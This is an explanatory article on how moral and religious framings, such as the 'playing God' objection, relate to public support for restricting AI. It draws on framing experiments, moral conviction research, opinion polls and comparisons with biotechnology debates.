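# How moral and religious framings shape public support for AI restrictions

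## What is a moral or religious framing, and how is its effect measured?

People argue about whether a new technology is safe and useful, and many also ask whether it is morally wrong. Opponents of genetically modified (GM) food, embryonic stem cell research and synthetic biology have accused scientists of "playing God", or taking on a role or power that does not properly belong to humans. Others have objected that the products are suspect because they are unnatural. People now say similar things about artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them want governments to restrict it.

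A moral framing presents an issue as a matter of right and wrong, not only of costs and benefits. A religious framing presents it through religious ideas, texts or authorities. The two overlap but are not the same. An atheist can call it wrong to let a machine decide who dies, and a pastor can quote scripture in favour of medical AI. Studying how these framings affect support for AI restrictions means asking what people believe, how an argument affects those beliefs, and what governments then do. Public opinion and policy can differ. Most people in a country may think AI unnatural while no law restricts it, and a government can pass a ban on moral grounds that few voters share.

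### Frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. Researchers use the word for two different things. An equivalency frame puts the same facts in different words. "The system gets 90 diagnoses in 100 right" and "the system gets 10 diagnoses in 100 wrong" carry the same information, so a reader who approves after one sentence and disapproves after the other has reacted only to the wording. An emphasis frame draws attention to particular considerations. One article on AI companions might focus on lonely people who feel better, and another on the idea that friendship with a machine is counterfeit. A reader who changes her mind after the second article may not have made a mistake, since it may have reminded her of something she cares about.

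Political psychologists often model an attitude as a sum of considerations, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a voter is considering an AI ban. He scores its safety benefit at +2, its economic cost at −3, and the idea that humans should not make minds at +4, with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The sum is −0.3, so he leans against the ban. A sermon then makes the last idea more prominent in his mind, changing the weights to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The sum is now +1.3, so he supports the ban, although his beliefs have not changed.

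Nearly all moral and religious arguments about AI are emphasis frames, which stress some considerations over others. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found a moderate effect of d = 0.50. This means that the average answers under two wordings lay half a standard deviation apart (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers spread). But those experiments compared wordings such as "lives saved" and "lives lost", not arguments like those in a sermon. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) is a better guide to political argument. It pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. An argument that changes answers about an AI ban may therefore change few votes.

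Survey questions frame issues too. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews opinion research, mainly from North America and Europe, and warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters word the question, whom they sample and when they ask. A poll about "protecting people from dangerous AI" and a poll about "banning AI research" can find different levels of support even if nobody has changed their mind.

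### The belief, the argument and the messenger

Suppose a bishop writes in a newspaper that building an artificial mind usurps God's role and that parliament should forbid it, and a reader says she agrees. She may have believed this for years, the argument may have persuaded her, or she may trust the bishop and would have agreed just as readily if he had supported the project.

The political scientist James Druckman has proposed a framework for persuasion research that treats speakers, receivers and message content separately. A researcher can test the argument by changing the text while keeping a bishop's name on it, and can test the messenger by showing the same text to some readers under a bishop's name and to others under an engineer's. She has to measure readers' existing beliefs before they see the text, because answers given afterwards may reflect it.

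A religious framing can work through any of the three. A study that finds strong opposition to AI among churchgoers has measured their beliefs, but it doesn't show whether sermons produced them.

### Moral conviction

A moral conviction is an attitude a person holds as a matter of right and wrong. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from preferences and conventions. An attitude can be strong without being moral, as when a football fan cares enormously about his club but thinks it perfectly fine that his neighbour supports another. Americans think it wrong to drive on the left in the United States but not in Britain, so that rule is a convention. By contrast, people treat their moral convictions as true everywhere.

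Researchers measure moral conviction by asking how far a person's feelings about an issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", with five answers from "not at all" to "very much". Longer versions add items about moral principles and fundamental questions of right and wrong. The researchers don't decide beforehand which issues count as moral. Abortion is a moral issue for many people, but Skitka and colleagues point out that for some it is a practical preference and for others a matter of loyalty to a church's doctrine. They also warn against substituting other measures for moral conviction. A poll on how *important* AI is to voters does not measure it, and importance and moral conviction can even relate to other attitudes in opposite directions.

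Across 21 issues, people who scored higher on moral conviction were more likely to see their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match) and as valid for everyone (0.44). These correlations are substantial for survey research, though the first leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. In a second pooled analysis, of 39,085 cases, people with stronger moral conviction were more likely to vote and take part in activism, and the association was equally strong on the left and the right. Stronger moral conviction also goes with less willingness to compromise.

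In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld the power of states to decide whether to legalize physician-assisted suicide. The strength of people's moral conviction about the issue was the best predictor of whether they accepted the ruling, and their earlier view of the Court's legitimacy was a weaker one. This was true regardless of how much they saw their attitude as a *religious* conviction. So a researcher who records only church attendance will miss some of the moral opposition to a technology, and will probably count some opposition as moral when it isn't.

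Researchers measure a related idea, "protected values", by asking whether something should be forbidden no matter how great the benefits. Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *The Problem with Morality*, consider the difference between the two research traditions mostly one of method. The method still affects how many people count as morally opposed, since a person can say that AI-written eulogies offend her core moral beliefs and yet accept them if the benefits are large enough.

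Issues also move in and out of the moral domain. Most people once saw smoking as a matter of taste, but over 50 or 60 years many came to see it as a moral issue. Skitka and colleagues recount that American abortion restrictions began with worries about medical licensing and with doctors who wanted less competition from midwives. Psychologists call the shift from a preference or practical question to a moral one moralization. In the studies Skitka and colleagues review, strong emotion predicts this shift more reliably than a judgement that something does harm. Whether people see AI as a moral issue may also change.

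### Moral foundations theory

Which moral ideas could an argument about AI appeal to? The best-known list comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. They proposed that people everywhere share a few intuitive moral concerns, which cultures then develop in different ways:

- harm, or care for those who suffer
- fairness
- loyalty to one's group
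- respect for authority
- purity, which covers disgust, sanctity and the natural order

In studies using moral foundations theory, American conservatives tend to score higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberals score slightly higher on harm and fairness. Under this theory, the objections that AI is unnatural or plays God belong mostly with purity. One purity item in the original questionnaire is the statement that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed.

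The toughest criticism of the theory also concerns purity. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues reviewed the published research from 1990 to 2019 and found about nine different meanings of the word, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They argue that these meanings share only the absence of obvious harm to another person, and that a category defined by what it leaves out cannot be a separate part of the moral mind. On their account, people condemn "impure" acts because they perceive harm in them. Their argument fits a well-known case from India, where Brahmins told interviewers that a son should not eat chicken soon after his father's death. To an outsider this looks like a rule about purity, but the Brahmins also believed that the meal would harm the father by keeping his soul from reaching the afterlife.

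Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) extended this argument with twelve studies in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*. They found that people disagreed about who is especially vulnerable to harm, and "the Divine" was one of the four clusters of possible victims. These assumptions about vulnerability usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than the moral foundations did.

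The theory's defenders have conceded some points, but not this one. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) accept that scores on the original questionnaire did not compare well across countries. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the people psychologists usually study.) They wrote a new questionnaire, collected data from 25 populations, and split fairness into equality and proportionality, but they kept purity.

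Framing research can leave much of this dispute unresolved. Gray and colleagues themselves find strong evidence that purity matters in moral *rhetoric*, and frames consist of rhetoric. The foundations are a useful list of themes for arguments. Treating a "purity" score as the cause of someone's opposition to AI is much harder to justify.

### What a survey can show, and what takes an experiment

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) maps survey answers as a network and reports that fear of uncontrollable AI goes together with heightened concern about misinformation and insufficient regulation. Fear may lead people to want rules, but people who already want rules may also adopt the fear as a reason, or a general distrust of institutions may cause both. Researchers can adjust for traits such as age, education or party, but only for those they measured. Interviewing the same people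 repeatedly helps establish which attitude came first, though a third trait may still cause both.

The same difficulty applies to religion. If weekly churchgoers favour an AI ban more than other people do, it could be because of their theology or because they are older.

A randomized experiment avoids this problem by assigning texts to readers at random. The groups then differ only by chance in age, faith, politics and everything else, so a gap in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text. Experimenters can't assign people a religion, so experiments in this field test religious messages, and evidence about the effect of faith itself remains correlational.

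Here is an invented example. A researcher recruits 1,000 people and sends 500 at random to read a short argument that building advanced AI is playing God. The other 500 read a text of the same length about something unrelated. Then everyone says whether they support a ban. In the first group 52% do, in the second 46%. The treatment effect is the difference:

52% − 46% = 6 percentage points

Another 1,000 people would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error expresses how much the difference would typically vary by chance:

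√(0.52 × 0.48 / 500 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 500) ≈ 0.0316, or 3.16 points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6.2 points. The estimated effect of 6 points therefore has a range of −0.2 to +12.2, which just includes zero. If the argument had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur in roughly 6 out of 100 experiments.

The study is too small to show whether the argument changed support for a ban. The best single estimate is an effect of 6 points, but effects of 2 and 10 points are about equally compatible with the data, and the range includes zero. It would therefore be a mistake to report either that the argument created a majority for a ban or that it had no effect. With 4,000 people and the same percentages, the margin of error would shrink to 3.1 points and the range would exclude zero.

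Claims about subgroups require far larger samples still. Suppose half of the original 1,000 people are religious and the researcher wants to know whether the argument works better on them than on the rest. She is now comparing two differences, each estimated from half the sample, so her margin of error doubles to about 12 points. This wider margin matters whenever a claim that a religious message moved only believers rests on a modest sample.

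### Why biotechnology is the usual comparison

AI is a fairly new subject for opinion research. A database that Dreksler and colleagues draw on holds about 1,800 survey questions on AI, from studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. Pollsters in Europe have asked about biotechnology since the early 1990s, and psychologists have studied moral opposition to GM food in some detail. Churches took organized positions on embryo research. Many countries ban human cloning for reproduction, and several European states forbid farmers to grow GM crops. Biotechnology's longer record therefore lets researchers trace an objection from private belief through public argument into law more fully than they yet can for AI.

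Researchers have begun to ask the same kind of question about AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* examines whether opposition to four AI applications stems from moral conviction. But "AI" is less specific than "GM food", which weakens the comparison. Dreksler and colleagues call AI a varied and shifting concept, and they find that support differs widely by application. While a shopper who refuses a GM tomato knows roughly what she is refusing, two people who say they oppose "AI" may be thinking of things as different as a chatbot and a weapon.

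### Kinds of AI restriction

"Restricting AI" is just as loose. An AI restriction is any public rule that limits AI, and the main kinds run roughly from narrow to sweeping:

- A limit on a single use, such as a rule that no machine may pass a criminal sentence or pose as a therapist for children.
- Conditions on use, such as labels on AI-generated material or a human review of each decision.
- Licensing, under which a company needs official approval before it builds or releases certain systems.
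- A cap on scale, for instance on the computing power that a developer may use to train one system.
- A pause, which stops the development of more powerful systems for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition.
- A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities across nearly all intellectual tasks.

A moral objection can be a reason to support some of these restrictions but not others. Someone who thinks that only God should make minds has a reason to want the last, but no particular reason to want labels on advertisements. Someone who thinks that only a human being should judge another may want the first and have little concern about the rest.

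Equally strict rules can differ in other ways that voters may care about. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features the researchers vary. The proposals differ in purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), author (government authorities or technology firms) and level (national or international). The experiment can measure how much support a rule loses when technology firms write it, but not how much a moral argument adds, because none of the proposals includes one.

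## How much support is there for restricting AI, and does religion predict it?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but how much more they appear to want depends heavily on the question pollsters ask. In September 2026 alone, support for pausing or stopping the development of advanced AI ranged from 30% in one national poll to 68% in another. Religion seems to predict these answers less well than the biotechnology debates would suggest. Religious people have been warier than others of nanotechnology, stem cell research and gene editing, but the few studies that have looked for a similar gap on AI have found a small one, none, or one in the opposite direction.

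### Support for regulation in general

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans, 56% among independents and 57% among people who said they love the technology. Overall support had been 60% in December 2025.

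The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center got a similar result with a different question. In June and July, 68% of the 1,320 people it polled said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 22% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". In February and March, 65% had said "too little". If we treat the two polls as separate random samples, the margin of error on that three-point rise is about 3.6 points, so it could easily be chance.

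Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of respondents in an August poll wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Three different questions therefore drew clear majorities. But "more regulation" can mean anything from labels to a ban, so these figures show which direction people favour but not how far they would go.

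The answers are also a poor measure of how much people care. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, 21% included AI, three times the share in December 2025 and about level with crime and taxes. But 61% picked inflation and the cost of living. A politician could reasonably conclude that voters would welcome AI rules but that few would punish her for not passing any.

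### Slow down, pause or stop?

The Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago (AP-NORC) polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Of these, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

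The first figure almost matches one from seven months before. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%, from a survey of 5,119 adults in February. It looks as though opinion stood still, but Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", while nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents picked a pace. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares who said "too quickly" were:

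Pew, February: 63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%

AP-NORC, September: 64 / (64 + 25 + 8) ≈ 66%

This is probably because people with no firm view tend to say the pace is about right, or even too slow, when a pollster nudges them to choose, though it could also reflect a fall in concern. Either way, two headline figures within a point of each other can come from rather different sets of answers.

"Too fast" is also a judgement about AI, not a policy. Polls that asked about policy in September produced more varied results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Nine days earlier, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress had released a seemingly opposite finding. More than two-thirds of likely voters supported a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced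 AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

Three other polls help explain the difference. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans about an immediate pause. The firm Public First conducted a poll for the news outlet Politico, and The Express Tribune reported the results in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for the pace of AI development.

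| Poll | Respondents | What the pollster offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters; released 9 September 2026 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
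| Public First, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults; released 30 September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

Much of this range probably comes from the number of answers each poll offered. Quinnipiac's respondents could say that AI should slow down, and nearly half did. Data for Progress offered only support and opposition, so respondents who wanted AI slowed but not stopped had to choose one of those.

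Suppose the same 100 people had answered both polls, with 30 who wanted to stop and 47 who wanted to slow down. If everyone who wanted to stop backed the bill, along with four-fifths of those who wanted to slow down, support would be:

30 + 0.8 × 47 = 67.6, or about 68%

If only two-fifths of the people who wanted to slow down had also backed a pause, support would be about 49%, close to what Public First found. These fractions are invented, but they show that the polls could all describe the same public, in which a minority wants to stop, a larger group wants to slow down, and the larger group will often accept a pause if a poll offers nothing milder. The CBS headline is also consistent with this.

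Some pollsters also build a reason into the answer. People who told Public First that development should pause also had to agree that AI is "good enough". That answer didn't fit anyone who wants a pause because they think today's AI is bad, and about a fifth of the sample chose neither side. Fox News also attached a reason to each option in a December 2025 poll of registered voters. About 8 in 10 chose careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The word "careful" is easy to agree with, although the other option had a patriotic argument in its favor.

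A question that mentions a downside is a better test of support. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 86% were in favour, with 9% against. That is the highest support for any concrete rule in these polls, though a condition on developers is much milder than a ban.

Another problem with the Data for Progress question is that it combines two policies. A voter might support a permanent ban on superintelligence but oppose a pause on other advanced AI. She can give only one answer, so we can't tell which policy drew the 68% support. The phrase "until safety is proven" in the Future of Life Institute's question makes the pause sound temporary, but nobody has agreed on what would count as proof, so the pause might last indefinitely.

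The high figures may still reflect real support. Support for the Sanders/Casar proposal reached 63% even among Republicans, and voters would also judge a real bill as a package. But campaigners who cite 68% for a pause and companies that cite 30% for a stop would each be quoting a real poll while leaving out the option people seem to like best.

The more serious limitation for studying moral framing is that all these questions are about risk, safety, benefits or competition. A respondent who believes that building a superhuman mind usurps God's place would give the same answer as one who fears a cyberattack. Responses about specific fears do suggest that many people's concerns are fairly practical. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing harm. People who mainly worry about misuse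 may be satisfied with rules against particular uses, without a ban on building superhuman minds.

### An earlier baseline: bans on smarter and sentient machines

Majority support for an outright ban predates the warnings and incidents of 2026. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presents the first results of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The researchers surveyed 1,232 US adults in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and put the same questions to 1,169 others in April and May 2023. They ran a supplementary survey of 1,099 people that summer. They matched each sample to the census on age, gender, race, income and education.

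In the 2023 results, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. Fear of accidents doesn't obviously explain the second figure, since being sentient doesn't determine whether an AI is dangerous.

Someone might want to ban sentient AI for at least three reasons. They may see it as a rival to humans, worry that people would mistreat a being that can suffer, or think that creating artificial feeling is wrong regardless of the consequences. The survey gives some support to the first two. People felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, and 71% agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, while 38% supported giving them legal rights. Since 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, at least 40% of the sample must have both supported a ban and agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect. These views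 are consistent, just as many people oppose breeding animals for fur and also think that the animals should be treated decently.

Before the 2021 survey, four of the researchers recorded predictions for 82 of its 86 questions. Moral concern for AI and the tendency to see minds in it were both higher than they had predicted.

The AIMS percentages also need some caution, because some questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, such as "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs", and some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read. The survey defined terms such as "sentience", so respondents at least had a common starting point. They also didn't regard the subject as remote, since their median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years.

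The 63% in 2023 and 68% in 2026 can't be compared as a trend, because the AIMS question covered only a ban and the Data for Progress question covered a ban and a pause. Repeated questions are better evidence of change, and the figures for the two reported above, from Navigator and Annenberg, rose by six and three points respectively within a year. Opinion has probably hardened somewhat, but the share of people who think AI belongs among the government's top priorities has changed more.

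### Outside the United States

Majorities in other countries also want rules, though the international surveys are older than the latest American ones and their questions are milder. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025 and found that 70% thought AI needed regulation. In Britain, *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) found that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with the technology, up from 62% two years before.

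A British respondent who would feel more comfortable with a law in place may be keen to use AI and just want someone to check it. The figure is a sign of demand for rules but is of very little use for judging demand for a pause.

### Religion and earlier technologies

If moral and religious ideas drive support for restrictions, religious people ought to answer differently from others. With several earlier technologies, they did.

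Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, is a revealing case because it has no obvious connection with any religious doctrine. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2009), in *Religious Beliefs and Public Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology in Europe and the United States*, asked Americans the same questions that pollsters had asked Europeans. Americans were less likely than people in many European countries to call nanotechnology morally acceptable. More religious countries tended to show lower moral acceptance, even after the researchers allowed for each country's scientific output and its pupils' performance in science.

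A pattern across countries doesn't prove that the religious individuals in each country are the ones who object. For example, richer regions may vote for one party while richer people vote for the other. *Religiosity as a Perceptual Filter* (Brossard, Scheufele and colleagues, 2009) studied individuals and found that Americans with stronger religious beliefs were less supportive of public funding for nanotechnology.

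The "filter" in that title refers to a difference in how strongly perceived benefits are tied to support, which is more specific than a gap in average support. In earlier surveys, people who saw more benefits in nanotechnology tended to like it more, but this link was weaker among the more religious. If that is right, a scientist who lists the benefits of a new technology will win over fewer people in a devout audience, even if they believe the benefits are real.

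Embryonic stem cell research is different because it draws a specific religious objection. It destroys human embryos, which the Catholic Church, among others, teaches have the moral claims of a human life. *Religion and the public ethics of stem-cell research* (Allum, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2017) compared surveys from 2005 and found that religious conviction was more strongly associated with opinion in the United States than in Canada or Europe. Yet majorities in all three places, and many strongly religious people, supported the research under tight regulation.

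Gene editing shows one of the larger gaps by religious commitment. In a 2018 Pew survey, *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies Depend on How It Would Be Used*, 73% of Americans with low religious commitment thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease later in life, compared with 46% of those with high commitment. Pew measured commitment by attendance, prayer and the importance of religion to respondents. The 27-point gap is wider than the gap between the parties on most AI questions, but it is not adjusted for age, education or politics.

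Religiosity predicted wariness of these technologies more strongly in the United States than in Europe, but it was far from a perfect predictor in either. Nearly half of the most religious Americans accepted a use of gene editing that many people would expect them to reject.

### Does the gap carry over to AI?

There is much less evidence on religion, partly because Navigator, AP-NORC and Public First broke down their headline findings by party but not by religion.

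The best early test predates the chatbot era. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and used regression to adjust for other traits. People with no religious affiliation were somewhat more supportive of developing AI, but born-again Christians were no different from other people. If attitudes to AI had followed the same pattern as attitudes to stem cells, one would have expected born-again Christians to stand out.

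Holding other traits constant matters a good deal, because in the United States religion overlaps with party, and party predicts opinion on AI. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow reports, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Imagine that 60% of weekly churchgoers are Republicans and 40% Democrats, that among people who never attend the split is 35% to 65%, and that only party affects opinion. The shares who say "too quickly" would then be:

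Weekly churchgoers: 0.40 × 76 + 0.60 × 54 = 62.8%

Never attend: 0.65 × 76 + 0.35 × 54 = 68.3%

Churchgoers would appear 5.5 points more relaxed about AI even if religion had no effect. If religious objections made them less relaxed by the same amount, the two differences would cancel out and the raw figures would show no gap.

Sex could instead make the effect of religion look larger than it is in a raw comparison, because American women are on average both more religious than men and more anxious about AI. Navigator Research found that 45% of women were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 34% of men. Age probably matters less than one might guess. In the summer poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those over 65 said the government had done too little, with the age groups between them slightly lower.

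After such adjustments, a modest difference remains in Zhang and Dafoe's results between the religiously unaffiliated and everyone else. That difference is in support for *developing* AI in 2018, when most people had never used a chatbot, so it may not apply to support for a ban on superintelligence now.

How a researcher defines groups can matter as much as the controls. This is true even of party, which is far easier to record than faith. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published two counts from its February–March poll. In one, 72% of 115 independents said "too little", and in the other, 61% of 162 did, presumably because the two counts defined independents differently. "Religious" is even less precise, since it can mean belief, attendance, prayer or a label inherited from one's parents.

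European evidence also suggests that religion is not prominent in how most people think about AI rules. Europeans rarely named religious beliefs when AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, looked at what they want such rules to protect. This is weak evidence about motives, since people can oppose AI for religious reasons without thinking their religion needs protection from it.

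### Evidence that points the other way

Some studies suggest that religion can make people more open to AI. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. The researchers prompted some people to think about God, then offered recommendations from a human or an AI system on matters ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. Those prompted to think about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendation. Karataş and Cutright argue that thoughts of God make people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes and weakens their preference for a human adviser.

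Random assignment is a strength, but the experiments tested the effect of a passing thought rather than lifelong faith, and experiments of this type have a mixed record. Gomes and McCullough (2015) could not reproduce a well-known finding that reminders of God make people share more money with strangers. Accepting an algorithm's choice of mutual fund also doesn't show what a person thinks governments should allow.

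In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues examined whether religious people seek *moral* advice from AI chatbots. There was good reason to predict that they wouldn't, since the Vatican had warned against putting artefacts in God's place and an earlier study had found that exposure to robot preachers weakened religious commitment.

The researchers surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September, and balanced both samples by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. They measured religiosity by asking people how religious they were and, separately, by averaging how often they prayed and attended services. They also asked how often people sought moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more". On both measures and in both samples, more religious people were more open to AI moral advice.

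Zheng and colleagues' main explanation is that religious people ask for moral advice more often in general. Religious life gives people practice in consulting clergy, scripture and one another, and the researchers found that religious participants also turned more often to 13 other sources unrelated to AI or religion. A belief that chatbots have some authority on moral questions accounted for a smaller part of the link.

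That account is plausible, but the data are correlational, and loneliness or a recent crisis might lead people both to pray and to consult a chatbot. The correlation might also come from people who habitually tick high numbers, since the questions about prayer, advice from other sources and advice from AI all used the same seven-point frequency scale. But the simple question about religiousness used different labels and gave the same result. The samples were also mostly Christian, with only four Muslims and four Jews in each, so they provide almost no evidence about other faiths.

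It is hard to apply any of this to AI restrictions because many people who use AI also want it regulated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 63% of heavy AI users thought the government had done too little to regulate it, only eight points fewer than among people who don't use it at all. A churchgoer who asks a chatbot for moral advice may still want Congress to regulate the companies that make it.

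## What do people mean by "playing God", and does the objection predict opposition?

Researchers can learn little about what people object to from how religious they are. Studying the objections themselves is more direct, and the best-known is that scientists are "playing God". People have said this about genetics for decades, and psychologists have tested whether those who say it also oppose the technology, but there are very few such tests for AI.

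### The 1980 letter and *Splicing Life*

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that an inventor could patent a living organism, a bacterium engineered to break down oil. Days later the general secretaries of the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and the United States Catholic Conference sent President Jimmy Carter a joint letter on genetic engineering. They wrote that some people would always want to "correct" human minds and societies to fit their own vision, and added that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before."

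Most of the letter is more practical. The three leaders wanted to know who would control the experiments, who would benefit, and whether profit should decide how companies used new organisms. They pointed out that a government can withdraw a dangerous chemical such as DDT but may not be able to recall something that reproduces. They asked for public oversight, new patent laws and international guidelines, but not for a ban.

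A federal panel on medical ethics, the President's Commission, took up their concerns in *Splicing Life* (1982). It first asked scholars chosen by the three organizations to explain the theology behind the worry. The scholars said that humans are in some sense co-creators with God and have a duty to use their powers for human benefit. They worried about irresponsible uses of gene splicing (joining DNA from different organisms) but did not object to humans having the power to do it.

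The Commission then considered several meanings of the phrase. If playing God means interfering with nature, prescribing glasses also counts. In another sense nobody can interfere with nature, because everything people do, including gene splicing, obeys natural laws. If the phrase means acting against God's purposes, the objection needs a reason to think that gene splicing does so, and none of the appointed scholars gave one. The Commission also saw nothing wrong with crossing species lines as such, since breeders had long produced mules and tangelos. It was more troubled by part-human creatures that people might treat as slaves, but it thought scientists were nowhere near making them.

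This analysis reduced the objection to a warning about consequences, namely that people may lack the knowledge and wisdom to use godlike powers safely. The Commission found nothing inherently wrong or irreligious in gene splicing, but it called the objection a valuable reminder of responsibility and recommended an oversight body that geneticists would not dominate.

The President's Commission did careful work, but it favoured objections that can be restated as arguments about harm. It answered people who think the act itself is wrong with a promise of better supervision. In 1983, the Christian Science Monitor's *Gene splicing* made this complaint about the congressional hearings that followed, which dwelt on how to proceed rather than whether to. Many Americans seem to have cared about whether to proceed. The Commission itself mentions a National Science Foundation survey in which almost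 two-thirds of the public thought scientists should not pursue studies aimed at creating new life forms, even though Americans generally opposed restrictions on research. *Playing God and tampering with nature* (Carter, Mankad and colleagues, 2021) described these phrases as popular labels for real concerns, and noted that researchers were less keen to engage with deeply opposed groups than with ambivalent or supportive ones.

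### Four complaints under one name

People use "playing God" to express at least four complaints. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would satisfy the person complaining.

Some people mean that creating life or minds is God's work, and that humans who attempt it usurp his role. In biotechnology, the obvious example is a laboratory that builds a new organism, and no amount of safety testing would answer the objection. But believers disagree about which acts count. *A Theology for Synthetic Biology, Part 2 of 2*, from the Christian organization Reasons to Believe, argues that people have no choice but to play God, because God made them in his image and they imitate him whenever they design something. On this view, it is a sin to usurp God's *authority*, but using synthetic biology to help the sick is fine.

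The clearest case of usurping a divine role with AI would be building a conscious machine. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel warned in October 2026 that AI had revived an ancient urge to play God, but he also argued that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. If he is right, no engineer can take over God's role as a maker of minds. The wrong would have to lie in the attempt, or in treating the machine as though it had a mind, and a ban on conscious AI would forbid something that can't happen.

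Others mean that people don't know enough to do what they are doing. Gene drives, which spread a new trait rapidly through a wild population, are a good example because a mistake could spread too. Another is training an AI system far more capable than its developers when they can't predict how it will behave. The President's Commission cited Frankenstein's monster and the golem, a creature of Jewish legend made from dust, as stories of people who lose control of the world by trying to extend it. Those stories fit AI at least as well as bacteria. Better knowledge would resolve this objection, so someone who holds it could support a pause on AI and later agree to end it.

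The phrase can also refer to control over life and death. People may apply it to a prenatal test for desirable traits, which lets parents decide which fetus will be born, or to a drone that selects and fires on targets without human input. These objections call for opposite remedies, since people who object to selecting babies want humans to give up a decision, while people who object to the drone usually want a human to make it.

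Finally, people may object that someone has power and answers to nobody. The religious leaders of 1980 worried about companies that owned new forms of life, and people now worry about a few executives deciding whether to build superintelligence. An accountable regulator might satisfy this objector without any change to the technology. Ordinary people do use "playing God" this way. *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) reports a pilot study in which participants thought airline bosses who conspired to fix prices were playing God, although the bosses were not tampering with nature.

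### Do people oppose what they see as playing God?

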